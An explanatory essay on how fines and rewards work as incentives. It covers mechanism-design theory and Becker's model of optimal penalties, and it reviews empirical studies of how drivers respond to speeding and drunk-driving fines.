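# Fines and rewards as incentives: when penalties deter and when they backfire

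## What a fine and a bonus have in common

A fine takes money from someone who breaks a rule, and a reward gives money to someone who keeps it. Governments, employers and landlords use both, but the law tends to use them in different situations. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) points out that negligent drivers owe damages while careful ones win no prize, that thieves are punished while nobody is paid for not stealing, and that inventors get patents while people who invent nothing are not punished. A fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. When six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began to fine parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents almost doubled (Gneezy and Rustichini, *A Fine is a Price*, 2000).

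Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules so that people pursuing their own interests do what the rule-maker wants. Maskin (2024), in *Can We Use Math to Design a Brighter Future?*, calls it the engineering part of economics. Most economists start from an existing institution and ask what it will lead to, while a mechanism designer starts from the desired result and works back to a rule that would produce it. In his example of factory smoke, a government could ban the smoke, which would shut many businesses, or it could charge, say, $100 per metric ton. A company that emits ten tons would then pay $1,000, so it would have its own reason to emit less.

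The designer sets the rule and the money that goes with it. The designer is often a state or an employer, but when a home buyer and a builder negotiate a contract, *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007) counts both as the designers. The agent is the person or firm that then decides whether to comply.

Designers need incentives because they cannot see what everyone does. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) uses the standard term, moral hazard, for the problem of getting people to follow a plan when their actions are hard to monitor. A workable rule must satisfy two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that complying leave the agent at least as well off as breaking the rule. The participation constraint requires that taking part make no agent worse off than staying out (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Mechanism Design Theory*, 2007).

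Both tests rest on the old assumption that the agent is self-interested, which is unfair to many people. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, quotes the Chinese thinker Han Fei Tzu, who complained some two thousand years ago that the state had hundreds of offices to fill and hardly ten men of real integrity, and concluded that a ruler should rely on firm laws. Rasmusen accepts the point for designing organisations, but adds that some people are honest and that a simpler contract may suit them better.

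### The basic condition

Suppose a city wants restaurant owners to clean their kitchens thoroughly every month. Each cleaning costs an owner 100. An inspector visits without warning in one month out of five and never misjudges a kitchen. The owner's gain from breaking the rule, G, is therefore 100, and the chance that the city catches a breach, p, is 0.2. The city can set a fine, F, for a dirty kitchen and a reward, R, for a clean one.

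Say the city gives every owner R each month, and takes it back, along with F, only from an owner whom the inspector catches. Count from the position of an owner who has paid for the cleaning. That owner ends the month with R. An owner who skips the cleaning saves G, keeps the reward if no inspector comes, and loses both reward and fine if one does. On average the two choices bring in:

- cleaning: R
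- not cleaning: G + (1 − p)R − pF

Cleaning does at least as well when R ≥ G + (1 − p)R − pF. Subtract (1 − p)R from both sides, add pF to both, and what remains is

**p(F + R) ≥ G**

With G = 100 and p = 0.2, the fine and the reward together must come to at least 500. (At exactly 500 the owner has no reason to prefer either choice, and a careful city would add a little. The round number is easier to work with.)

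F and R appear in the condition only as a sum, so a fine of 500 with no reward satisfies it, as does a reward of 500 with no fine, or 250 of each. With only the reward, an owner who cleans has 500, and an owner who doesn't has 100 plus a four-in-five chance of 500, which also averages 500. With only the fine, an owner who cleans has 0, and one who doesn't has 100 and a one-in-five chance of losing 500, which also averages 0. Adding one unit to either the fine or the reward widens the payoff gap, the difference between what the owner expects from complying and from breaking the rule, by 0.2.

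A reward that the city takes back only if the inspector finds a dirty kitchen gives the owner the same incentive to clean as a fine. A reward of 500 on these terms amounts to a flat 500 for every owner and a fine of 500 for those who are caught. The flat part can't affect the decision to clean, because the owner gets it either way.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call this the incentive equivalence result. In their simplest case, an agent faces an effort that costs $99, and a promise of $100 works as well as a threat of $100. They also show that the result holds for a population whose costs differ. In the restaurant example, a total of 500 persuades every owner who can clean for 100 or less, and no others, however the city divides the 500 between fine and bonus. To persuade an owner whose cleaning cost is 130, the city would have to raise the total to 650, which it could do by increasing either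 the fine or the bonus.

The same reasoning applies when the designer sees only the results of the behaviour. Rasmusen describes a corporation whose executive can work hard, at a personal cost of 10, and so raise the chance of a 400 profit from 0.5 to 0.9. The corporation sees the profit but not the effort. Hard work is worth the executive's while only if pay after a good year exceeds pay after a bad one by at least 25, which is the cost of effort, 10, divided by the 0.4 that effort adds to the chance of a good year. The city's 500 is likewise 100 divided by 0.2. Rasmusen concludes that an incentive contract exists to create a difference between expected payoffs, and that either punishment or reward can create it.

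The condition also depends only on the chance of an inspection multiplied by the total of the fine and the bonus. If the inspector came in one month out of fifty, a total of 5,000 would give the same incentive as a total of 500 with inspections one month in five. This has led some economists to recommend rare checks and very high fines.

Economists call the equivalence first-order, meaning that it is the right place to start but smaller effects can disturb it. It assumes that agents weigh gains and losses by their averages and that gaining a dollar matters as much to them as losing one. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that when each extra $100 matters less as a person gets richer, losing $100 changes that person's welfare more than gaining $100 does, so a fine has a stronger effect than a bonus. Repeated rewards could even make an agent well off enough to stop making the effort. This correction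 is probably small for the amounts in the restaurant example, and for a business as opposed to a poor individual.

### What the split changes

Even if every division of the 500 between fine and bonus gives the same incentive, a city's choice among them still matters, because they differ in who pays, in whether owners want to be in the restaurant trade, and in how much an owner must have to lose.

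The city can pay the reward to every owner and take it back from those caught with a dirty kitchen, as above, or it can pay only the owners whom the inspector visits and finds with a clean kitchen. The incentive condition is the same in both cases. Under the second scheme, an owner who cleans expects pR and one who doesn't expects G − pF, so cleaning is worthwhile if p(F + R) ≥ G. The costs differ greatly, though, as the table shows for a city in which every owner complies.

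| Fine | Reward | City's cost per owner, reward withheld only on detection | City's expected cost per owner, reward paid only after a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 50 |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100 |

With the reward alone, the city pays 500 to every compliant owner under one scheme and an average of 100 under the other, since only one owner in five meets the inspector. With the fine alone and an inspector who makes no errors it pays nothing, since nobody has a dirty kitchen to fine. (The inspector's wages are the same in every row, so they drop out of the comparison.)

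Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest call the money that goes to unchecked agents wasted, but they offer two reasons why a sensible designer might still pay 500 for what 100 would buy. The first is trust. A designer who pays agents only after a check shows they complied can save money by quietly not checking, and agents who suspect this will stop complying. A designer who has already paid everyone has a reason to check, since that is the only way to get money back. The second reason is that some checks can prove a breach but never prove compliance. An investigation may find evidence that an official took a bribe, but it can't show that the official has never taken one. The designer therefore can't reward proven honesty, but can pay a good salary that the official forfeits if exposed.

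Fines and rewards differ in whether they leave the owner enough money to stay in business, which economists call the participation constraint. Under the fine alone, a compliant owner loses the 100 that cleaning costs. Under a reward of 500 that follows a clean inspection, the owner gets back 100 on average and breaks even. Under a reward that the city withholds only on detection, the owner is 400 ahead. Suppose a small café earns 60 a month before any cleaning. Under the fine alone, the café closes, because 60 covers neither the cleaning nor the 100 a month in expected fines for a dirty kitchen. Either reward keeps it open. Fines push people out of an activity and rewards draw them in, which the designer may or may not want. A city with too many bad restaurants, for example, might want some to close.

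The incentive to opt out can be strong enough to upset the equivalence between fines and bonuses. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2021) extends the usual model to agents who can opt out and who differ in more than their cost of complying, and to a designer that sometimes makes mistakes. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's *Selective Incentives* gives a numerical example. The designer judges wrongly one time in four, and the cost of complying varies evenly from 0 to 1. Some agents get a benefit of 1.5 from taking part, others only 0.5. With a fine of 1, half of the high-benefit agents comply and half break the rule, while a quarter of the low-benefit agents take part and comply and the rest stay out. If the fine is doubled, every high-benefit agent complies, but every low-benefit agent leaves, because even a compliant agent now risks a heavy mistaken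 fine. If 900 of 1,000 agents are low-benefit, the number who comply drops from 275 to 100. Breaches also drop, from 50 to none, so a designer who counted only breaches would conclude that the higher fine had worked.

Myerson gives a starker case, in which voluntary participation determines whether a project can go ahead. The project needs 100 of society's capital and returns 240 if it succeeds. A diligent manager succeeds half the time. A manager who abuses the position succeeds a quarter of the time but gains private benefits worth 30. Nobody can observe the manager's conduct, and the manager owns nothing. For the manager to prefer diligence, the wage for success and the punishment for failure must together be worth at least 120, which is 30 divided by the one-quarter difference in the chance of success. This condition alone allows any split between the two.

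With a wage of 120 and no punishment, society expects to lose 40 on the project. With a punishment of 120 and no wage, it expects to gain 20, but the manager expects to lose 60 and would not agree to the job. The cheapest arrangement a free person would accept is 60 of each, which loses society 10. So the project makes money only if society drops the participation constraint, the requirement that the manager accept the job freely. Myerson compares this to drafting an unwilling manager and threatening bodily harm. He connects it to Soviet industry, which in his view may have had to choose between a privileged class of managers and forced labour. His model is very simple for so large a piece of history, but without a participation constraint, punishment always looks cheaper to society than a wage.

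The remaining difference is how much the agent must be able to lose. A fine of 500 works only on an owner who has 500. If the till holds 200 and the city can reach nothing else, the fine is in effect 200 and its expected value is 40, so skipping a cleaning that costs 100 saves the owner 60 on average. Economists call such an upper bound on losses limited liability. A reward works even on an owner with no money, because the owner can lose only the reward, but the city must have the money to pay it.

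None of these differences makes a fine increase the behaviour it is meant to stop. In the basic condition, a larger F can only make complying more attractive relative to breaking the rule. A fine that is too small fails, so kitchens stay as dirty as they were and the city collects some money. A fine backfires, which is worse than failing, when it leads to more of the unwanted behaviour, as in Haifa, or when it leaves the amount unchanged and adds a new harm, as it would if the owners kept their dirty kitchens and began to bribe the inspector.

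## How large a fine has to be

If a designer pays no reward, the basic condition simplifies to F ≥ G/p, meaning the fine must be at least the agent's gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of detection. Everyday fines can fall short of this. Entorf (2012), in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions in Classical and Behavioral Models of Deterrence*, describes a driver who can pay 3 euros at a parking meter or pay nothing and face a one-in-ten chance of a 20-euro fine. Not paying saves 3 euros and costs 2 on average, so the fine would have to reach 30 euros before paying the meter cost no more than cheating.

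Thirty euros is the smallest fine that deters this driver. The city still has to decide how many drivers to try to deter and how many wardens to hire.

### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Becker (1974) put the problem in a form he admitted was strange. He asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. The answer to each is rarely zero, because catching people costs money.

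One half of the model is the supply of offences, the number people choose to commit at each chance of conviction (p) and level of punishment (F). A person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. Becker thought criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation, so he needed no special theory of criminal character. Raising either p or F reduces the number of offences, though the model doesn't specify by how much.

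The other half is a sum of costs, which the designer tries to make as small as possible:

- The net harm of the offences, which is what victims lose minus what offenders gain.
- The cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with p. By the figures Becker used, American governments spent more than $4 billion on police, courts and prisons in 1965, out of a total cost of crime of about $21 billion.
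- The cost of the punishments themselves. A fine costs society almost nothing, since the treasury gains what the offender loses, but a prison term takes years from the prisoner and money from the state.

Polinsky and Shavell (1984) concluded in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that, because prison costs society more than fines do, a court should impose the largest fine the offender can pay before adding any prison time.

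Subtracting the offender's gain from the harm looks odd for a burglary, and Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, was among those who questioned it. The model still works without the gain, and leaving it out mainly strengthens the case for deterring more would-be offenders, perhaps all of them.

### Harm divided by the chance of detection

A judge who sets a fine usually has no say over the police budget, so it helps to hold p fixed at first. An owner breaks the rule when G is greater than pF. If the aim is to stop only those breaches that do more harm than they bring in gain, the designer wants owners to break the rule when G is greater than h, where h is the harm. The two conditions match when pF = h, which gives

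**F = h/p**

The fine should equal the harm multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability that an offender is caught (Shavell 2003, *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*). If the harm is 100 and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the fine should be 200, and if they catch a quarter, it should be 400. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham put forward the same rule in 1789, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*.

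If a dirty restaurant kitchen does customers an average of 100 of harm a month and p is 0.2, the fine comes to 500. Earlier, 500 was the least that would persuade an owner whose cleaning cost 100. Here it is based on the harm, so owners clean unless that costs them more than the harm. An owner in an old building whose cleaning costs 130 leaves the kitchen dirty and pays an average of 100 a month in fines. By Becker's accounting this is the right result, because cleaning would cost 130 and prevent only 100 of harm. For acts that no gain could justify, such as tax evasion, there are no cases worth allowing, so any fine of h/p or more will do.

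Shavell shows that a fine based on the agent's gain, as the condition F ≥ G/p suggests, can fail to deter if a court underestimates the gain even slightly. Suppose an act earns the agent $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm, and the authorities are certain to catch it. If the court sets the fine equal to the gain but estimates the gain at $950, the agent still comes out $50 ahead. A fine based on the harm would deter the act even if the court badly underestimated the harm.

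Processing and collecting a fine also costs money. Polinsky and Shavell add that cost, k, to the fine, so that F = h/p + k. If it costs the city 40 to process each fine, the restaurant owner should pay 500 + 40 = 540. The 40 isn't divided by p because the city spends it only on offenders it has caught.

The rule can require very large fines. Polinsky and Shavell cite estimates that police made about three arrests for every thousand drunk-driving offences, and that each offence did $47.77 of expected harm in 1986 dollars. Dividing the harm by the chance of arrest gives a fine of about $16,000. The expected fine at the time was $12.82, roughly a quarter of the harm.

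In practice the hard part is estimating p, the probability that a violation is detected. Shavell gives the example of a restaurant with an unsafe kitchen. Inspectors might find the fault, an employee might report it, or a customer might notice it. The authority would have to estimate all of these chances and then defend the estimate against the owner's lawyer.

### Why the fine climbs to its maximum

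Now suppose the city can choose p as well as F. It has 1,000 restaurants, and each inspection costs 50. Every combination below has an expected penalty of 100, so the same owners clean their kitchens in each case.

| Chance of inspection in a month | Fine | Visits a month | Cost of visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 5,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 50,000 | 2 | 100 |

If the city cuts p, the chance of catching an offender, from 0.2 to 0.02, it must raise the fine from 500 to 5,000 to keep the same deterrent, but its inspection bill falls to a tenth. The larger fine costs no more to impose, so the city should keep cutting inspections and raising the fine until the fine equals everything the offender owns. It then needs only enough inspections to make that fine a deterrent.

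Becker wrote that if the supply of offences depended only on the product of p, the probability of conviction, and f, the punishment, the loss would be smallest with "lowering p arbitrarily close to zero and raising f sufficiently high". Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, recall the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's summary, "hang offenders with probability zero". They also note that the same logic applies to an employer who monitors staff, in what textbooks call a "boiling in oil" contract.

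In the table, the first tenfold increase in the fine saves the city 9,000 a month, the next saves 900, and another would save 90. Because most of the benefit comes from the first increases, a fairly small drawback of enormous fines would be enough to make the best fine much lower than the maximum.

Once the fine is at its maximum, the best p, the chance of being fined, is a little lower than h/F, the harm divided by the fine. Suppose the fine is 5,000 and p is 0.02, so the expected penalty equals the harm of 100. If the city cuts its visits by one per cent, the expected penalty falls to 99, and only owners whose cleaning costs between 99 and 100 stop cleaning. Each of them does 100 of harm but saves more than 99, a net loss of less than 1, while the city saves one per cent of its inspection budget. Shavell, who uses the same figures, concludes that some cut is always worthwhile. If checks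 are expensive and the harm is small, the best policy may be not to enforce the rule at all.

### Reasons to stop short of the maximum

The case for raising fines as detection becomes less likely depends on the assumption that a one-in-fifty chance of losing 5,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 100. Most people would find it worse, which economists call risk aversion. This seems at first to strengthen Becker's argument, because a rare, heavy fine deters risk-averse people more than a frequent, light one with the same average loss.

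People who break the rule anyway, like the owner of the old building, dread the larger fine, and their dread is a loss to them that benefits nobody else. Shavell traces how this loss reaches taxpayers. If a $1,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of being imposed is raised to $10,000, a 1 per cent chance would keep the average payment at $100. But because the larger fine is so frightening, the authorities might be able to cut the chance to 0.1 per cent and still deter the same people. Offenders would feel as badly off as before, but the treasury would collect an average of only $10 from each, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference. If that costs more than the authorities save on enforcement, the larger fine is a mistake. Shavell suggests that the best fine in such a case might be $300, though he gives the figure as an illustration and doesn't calculate it.

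*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) calculates the optimal fine for an example in which, with amounts multiplied here by 1,000, people have 12,000 each and an act does 1,000 of harm. Nine people in ten would gain 100 from the act, and the tenth would gain 1,000. Deterring everyone would cost too much, so the best policy deters only the nine. It sets a fine of 9,840, below the largest possible fine of about 11,900, with a 0.6 per cent chance of having to pay it. People who still commit the act pay 59 on average, but to them the risk feels as bad as paying 100 for certain.

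Risk aversion brings the best fine below the maximum, but in Kaplow's example the fine still takes more than four-fifths of what the offender has. If everybody obeys and inspectors never accuse an innocent owner, nobody bears the risk of being fined, so risk aversion is no longer a reason to lower the fine.

Some offenders also choose between a small breach and a large one. Suppose that no owner can lose more than 5,000, and that the city follows Becker in combining rare inspections with a high fine, so that the chance of inspection is one in fifty and the fine for any breach is 5,000. The owner of the old building saves 130 a month by not cleaning. The refrigerator has also failed, and renting a working one would cost 60 a month. A dirty kitchen causes 100 of harm, and a dirty kitchen with warm meat in it causes 500.

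| City's policy | Owner's net gain from a dirty kitchen | Owner's net gain from a dirty kitchen and warm meat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect 1 in 50; fine 5,000 for either | 130 − 100 = 30 | 190 − 100 = 90 |
| Inspect 1 in 50; fine 1,500 or 5,000 | 130 − 30 = 100 | 190 − 100 = 90 |
| Inspect 1 in 5; fine 500 or 2,500 | 130 − 100 = 30 | 190 − 500 = −310 |

Under the flat fine of 5,000, an owner who has decided not to clean has no reason to replace the refrigerator, because the fine is the same either way. Economists call the missing incentive marginal deterrence, a term that Polinsky and Shavell trace to Stigler. It gives people who will break the rule anyway a reason to break it less badly.

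The city can restore that reason by lowering the fine for the smaller breach to 1,500. The owner then rents a refrigerator. But the expected penalty for a dirty kitchen is now only 30, so every owner who would have to spend between 30 and 100 on cleaning stops doing it. A cut this deep could easily do more harm than good. But Polinsky and Shavell show that some cut, possibly a small one, is worthwhile when even the maximum fine does not deter everyone who should be deterred from the worse breach. Offenders who switch from the large breach to the small one spare society a net loss, while the first few owners whom the lower fine draws into the small breach gain about as much as the harm they do.

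More frequent inspection avoids the dilemma, as the last row shows. With one visit in five, the fines that match the harm are 500 and 2,500. An owner can pay either, and the larger breach is unprofitable. With one visit in fifty, the matching fines would be 5,000 and 25,000, and the owner doesn't have 25,000. Combining heavy fines with rare checks therefore makes it harder to punish large breaches more than small ones. The harm from warm meat may also offset what the city saves on inspectors.

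Police patrols and kitchen inspections raise a further difficulty, because one check covers many offences. An officer parked at the roadside sees drivers who litter and drivers who run red lights. Suppose the restaurant inspector also looks for leaking gas pipes, and a leak does 1,000 of harm on average. Even with the maximum fine of 5,000, the city has to inspect one restaurant in five for the expected penalty to equal the harm. The same inspections check for dirt, so a fine of 500 is enough for a dirty kitchen.

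Raising the fine for dirt to 5,000 would not let the city cut visits, since it needs them to check the gas pipes. The expected penalty for a dirty kitchen would rise to 1,000, ten times the harm, and the owner of the old building would start spending 130 to prevent 100 of harm. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when one level of checking covers many offences, fines should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst offences. If the city could send separate inspectors for dirt, Becker's logic would apply to dirty kitchens again.

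### Why real fines are so far below the maximum

Polinsky and Shavell compared the theory with American practice and found that most parking fines were below $50. The usual penalty for underpaying income tax was 20 per cent of the unpaid amount, and in 1995 the authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns. A taxpayer who withheld a dollar could therefore expect to pay about two cents on average, including both the dollar owed and the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell thought authorities could double many fines and cut enforcement without reducing deterrence.

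Risk aversion can't explain fines this low. Kaplow himself thought it an unlikely justification where a slightly higher fine would add only trivial risk. Raising a $50 ticket to $100, for example, would ruin hardly anyone.

The way people handle small probabilities can't explain why cities avoid rare checks with large fines. Becker's argument assumes that people weigh outcomes by their true chances, and many experiments show that they don't. Dhami and al-Nowaihi tested whether this explains the low fines we see by rebuilding the model on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, mind losses more than equal gains, and give small chances too much weight. On one curve they plot, a 20 per cent chance has a weight of about 0.28 and a 2 per cent chance a weight of about 0.14. Cutting inspections tenfold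 would then only halve their weight in the owner's mind, so the fine would have to rise by much less than ten times to compensate. Dhami and al-Nowaihi also prove that however small the chance, some fine is large enough to deter. Overweighting small chances therefore makes rare checks more attractive to a city.

Their proof assumes that fines have no upper limit and that people give some weight to every chance above zero. Shavell notes that people sometimes ignore small chances. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that the United States carries out executions so rarely, and after such delays, that the threat shouldn't deter a rational criminal. Dhami and al-Nowaihi reply that under the standard theory a terrible enough punishment deters however unlikely it is, though they allow that Levitt may be right that executions don't deter in practice. If so, criminals are treating a tiny chance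 as zero, and a city that inspected two kitchens in a thousand might find that owners had stopped thinking about inspections.

Becker reported that people with experience of the courts commonly thought a change in the certainty of punishment matters more than a change in its severity. Entorf's survey finds that most reviews of the evidence reach the same conclusion. If that holds, the trade in the first table, dividing p by ten and multiplying F by ten, leaves the city with more dirty kitchens. Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. Shavell suggested that many offenders can't pay a large fine, which would explain the same observation without assuming that they like risk. Under either explanation, this is a stronger objection to the maximal fine than risk aversion is.

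Fairness, which Becker's calculation leaves out, is also a strong explanation of why fines are not set very high. Many people think that a penalty should fit the seriousness of the act, whatever the chance of detection. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of double parking, for which even $100 might seem too much. To create an expected penalty of $10, wardens must catch one offender in ten if the fine is $100, but only one in a thousand if it is $10,000. A city that keeps the fine at $100 because the public thinks it fair must therefore check a hundred times as often. Very high fines may also be self-defeating, because juries may hesitate to convict and offenders may work harder to hide.

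Shared enforcement and marginal deterrence explain the general pattern better than the theory's other reasons. They predict modest fines for modest offences and steep ones for grave offences, which is what most legal codes contain. They don't explain why fines for serious harms are low too. Polinsky and Shavell cite a study of federal sentencing in the 1980s in which the monetary penalties courts imposed on companies averaged 33 per cent of the harm they had caused. That figure leaves out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Even so, under the rule F = h/p, total payments should exceed 100 per cent of the harm whenever some offenders escape, and Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society probably deters too little in many areas.

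## What happens to behaviour when fines get larger

Becker's case for rare checks and heavy fines depends on people responding to a heavier fine about as strongly as they respond to a greater chance of getting caught. Comparing people who got large fines with people who got small ones is not a reliable test of this, because the worst offenders tend to get the largest fines. For example, Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, made that comparison for Florida speeding tickets and found that drivers with heavier fines went on to commit more offences.

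Researchers measure the effect of larger penalties by comparing people who faced different ones for reasons that had little to do with how badly they had behaved. Many use a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a legal threshold with people just below it, since the two groups should be alike in everything but the penalty. They often report the result as an elasticity, the percentage by which offending changes when the penalty rises by one per cent.

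A heavier penalty can deter people who have never received it, which criminologists call general deterrence, and can change the behaviour of people who have, which they call specific deterrence. Both depend on what people know. Someone who has never paid a fine can respond to its size only if they know roughly what it is. Dušek and Traxler (2020) point out in *Learning from Law Enforcement* that someone who already knew everything would have no reason to change after paying, because the money is gone and the next offence costs the same as before. If drivers slow down after a ticket, they have probably learned something.

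### Whether drivers know the fine

Finland has tied some fines to income since 1921, partly to keep inflation from reducing their value. A driver caught 7 to 20 km/h over the limit pays a fixed sum of 140 to 200 euros. Above 20 km/h, the fine depends on the driver's income. The police calculate the value of one "day-fine" by taking monthly income after tax, subtracting 255 euros, dividing by 60 and taking off 3 euros for each dependant. A driver just over the 20 km/h threshold usually gets ten to twelve day-fines. Someone with no dependants who takes home 4,000 euros a month therefore pays 200 euros at 20 km/h over the limit and, with ten day-fines, 624 euros at 21. There is no ceiling, and in 2019 the police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen 120,680 euros.

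A driver who knew this schedule, and would otherwise have gone 22 or 23 km/h over the limit, would have good reason to stop at 20. Speeds would then cluster just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no bunching in the speeds of all cars passing some 500 roadside sensors, or in police camera tickets from 2018 to 2020, which could be matched to the drivers' tax records. There was none even among the best-paid quarter of drivers, whose fine rises by about 500 euros at the threshold.

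Finns may still respond to speeding fines. Speeds in the same records cluster around the limit, and the test can detect only a response to the jump in the fine at 20 km/h over it. Most of the sensors are also in places without a camera. But Kaila found one site with both, a ring road near Helsinki, and speeds there peaked sharply at the limit and again did not cluster at the threshold.

Kaila concludes that Finnish drivers don't understand their complicated schedule of fines and instead picture a fine that climbs steadily with speed. Drivers might also know about the jump but find it too much trouble to aim just below it, since they would have to allow for the error of their own speedometer and for the 3 km/h or 3 per cent that the police take off each reading. But a 2018 study by Traxler and colleagues, which Kaila cites, found that German drivers clearly bunch below the speeds at which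 their fines go up. Germany's schedule is simpler, because it is stable and the same for every driver.

Ignorance of penalties extends beyond traffic offences. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, writes in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that harsher laws deter little partly because criminals know little about the punishments for specific crimes.

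People can also overestimate the chance of getting caught, which can deter them for a while. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level above 0.08 per cent. Deaths and serious injuries on the roads fell, especially late on weekend nights, but soon began to rise again. Roodman (2017), in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, cites the researcher H. Laurence Ross, who thought the publicity had made drivers overestimate the risk. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven, and drivers had apparently worked out that the risk was low.

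### What people learn from a fine

Kaila also followed the drivers whom cameras had caught on either side of the Finnish threshold. Those just above it had paid on average 204 euros more. Of those just below it, 13.7 per cent committed another traffic offence within six months. The share was 2.2 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, lower among those just above. The gap was 2.8 points at nine months and 1.1 points at twelve, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The type of fine does not affect the cost of the next offence or the risk of losing one's licence, so drivers probably reoffended less because their beliefs about fines had changed.

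Because the fine depends on income, the size of the jump differs a great deal between drivers.

| Drivers, by income | Average monthly income after tax (euros) | Rise in fine at the threshold (euros) | Change in share reoffending within six months (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,011 | 52 | +0.1 |
| Second quarter | 1,951 | 103 | −2.4 |
| Third quarter | 2,625 | 187 | −2.8 |
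| Highest quarter | 4,746 | 499 | −4.5 |

The standard errors on the last column are between 1.6 and 2.0 points, so only the fall in the best-paid quarter is clearly more than chance. Kaila found little sign that better-paid drivers react more to fines in general. At 15 km/h over the limit, where the fixed fine rises by the same small amount for everyone, the four groups reacted weakly and about equally.

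Kaila also calculated that a flat increase of 215 euros, almost the same as the present average rise, would cut reoffending as much as the income-based one does. But it would leave the lowest-paid quarter with a fine of 415 euros, about 41 per cent of a month's income, which some of them could not pay. The calculation rests on the uncertain estimates in the table, and a different assumption about the lowest-paid drivers lowers the increase needed to 153 euros.

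Why the effect fades is less clear. In Kaila's model, a driver who expects a modest fine gets a large one, concludes that fines rise more steeply with speed than expected, and slows down. Smaller fines afterwards lower that estimate until the driver speeds up again. Forgetting would produce much the same pattern. Drivers with a ticket in the previous four years reacted about three times as strongly as first-time offenders, which fits the learning explanation badly because they should have had less to learn.

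In Florida the size of a speeding fine depends partly on the officer. About a third of the Highway Patrol's speeding tickets list a speed of exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit, just below the point where the fine rises by 75 dollars, and fewer than one in a hundred list 8 or 10. Officers cause this bunching, not drivers. Many write down a lower speed than they measured, as a favour, while about a quarter of them almost never do. (For this reason Kaila used only camera tickets.) Two similar drivers in the same county and on the same shift can therefore get different fines if different officers stop them.

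Goncalves and Mello studied 1.7 million tickets from 2007 to 2016. Raising a fine by 125 dollars cut the share of drivers who committed a new traffic offence in the next year by 1.6 percentage points. The share who committed a new speeding offence fell by 1.4 points, or 8.5 per cent. The elasticity is −0.07 for all offences and −0.13 for speeding, so doubling the fine would reduce repeat speeding by about 13 per cent. The effect lasted about a year and then faded. Crashes also fell, by 0.2 to 0.3 points, though the evidence is weaker.

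These officers were not randomly assigned to drivers, so the strict ones might have stopped different kinds of drivers. This is unlikely to explain the result, because Goncalves and Mello found that strict and lenient officers wrote about as many tickets, to drivers with similar records. However, the data include only offences that led to a ticket, so a driver who still speeds but has learned to look out for patrol cars would count as reformed.

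Officers tended to give the full fine to drivers who were more likely to reoffend, and those drivers responded to it least. The drivers whom officers let off would have responded about 40 per cent more strongly than the main estimate implies. Fairness may justify saving the heavy fines for the worst drivers, but doing so reduced deterrence somewhat in Florida. In the Finnish study, by contrast, previous offenders responded most, and neither study explains the difference.

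Dušek and Traxler used data from speed cameras in Říčany, a town outside Prague, which record every trip past them, legal or not. The data cover more than a million cars. Anyone more than 14 km/h over the limit gets a ticket automatically, though drivers don't know the exact threshold. Drivers just above it, who got a ticket, were 70 per cent less likely to get one later than drivers just below it, who did not. The share of ticketed drivers' trips above the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent and stayed down for at least two years.

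The Czech speeding fine rises from about 40 dollars to 85 above a certain speed. Doubling the fine made no clear difference on average, and had an effect only in conditions that favour fast driving. After a ticket, drivers slowed to just under the speed limit, rather than to just under the hidden threshold for fines. They learn from one ticket that the town enforces the limit, but learn little about how much speeding it tolerates or how the fine is calculated, which Dušek and Traxler call coarse learning. If the town published its threshold, some drivers might speed up to it.

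The Czech and Finnish results seem to differ on whether a larger fine matters, perhaps because the Czech increase was only 45 dollars. In Finland, reoffending fell by roughly one percentage point for each extra 100 euros, and the Florida rate is similar. At that rate, a 45-dollar increase would cut reoffending by about half a point, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The lasting effect in Říčany is harder to reconcile with the fading elsewhere. One possible reason is that the Czech comparison is between drivers who got a ticket and drivers who did not, and those who had learned that the cameras worked probably kept driving past them.

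Some punishments combine a fine with other penalties. Hansen (2015), in *Punishment and Deterrence*, studied drivers whom the police in Washington State had tested for alcohol. Above a blood alcohol level of 0.15, the minimum fine for a first offence rises from 865.50 dollars to 1,120.50, the minimum jail time from 24 to 48 hours, and the loss of licence from 90 days to a year. The penalties for a later offence are the same on both sides of that level. Drivers just above 0.15 were 9 per cent less likely to reoffend within four years than drivers just below it.

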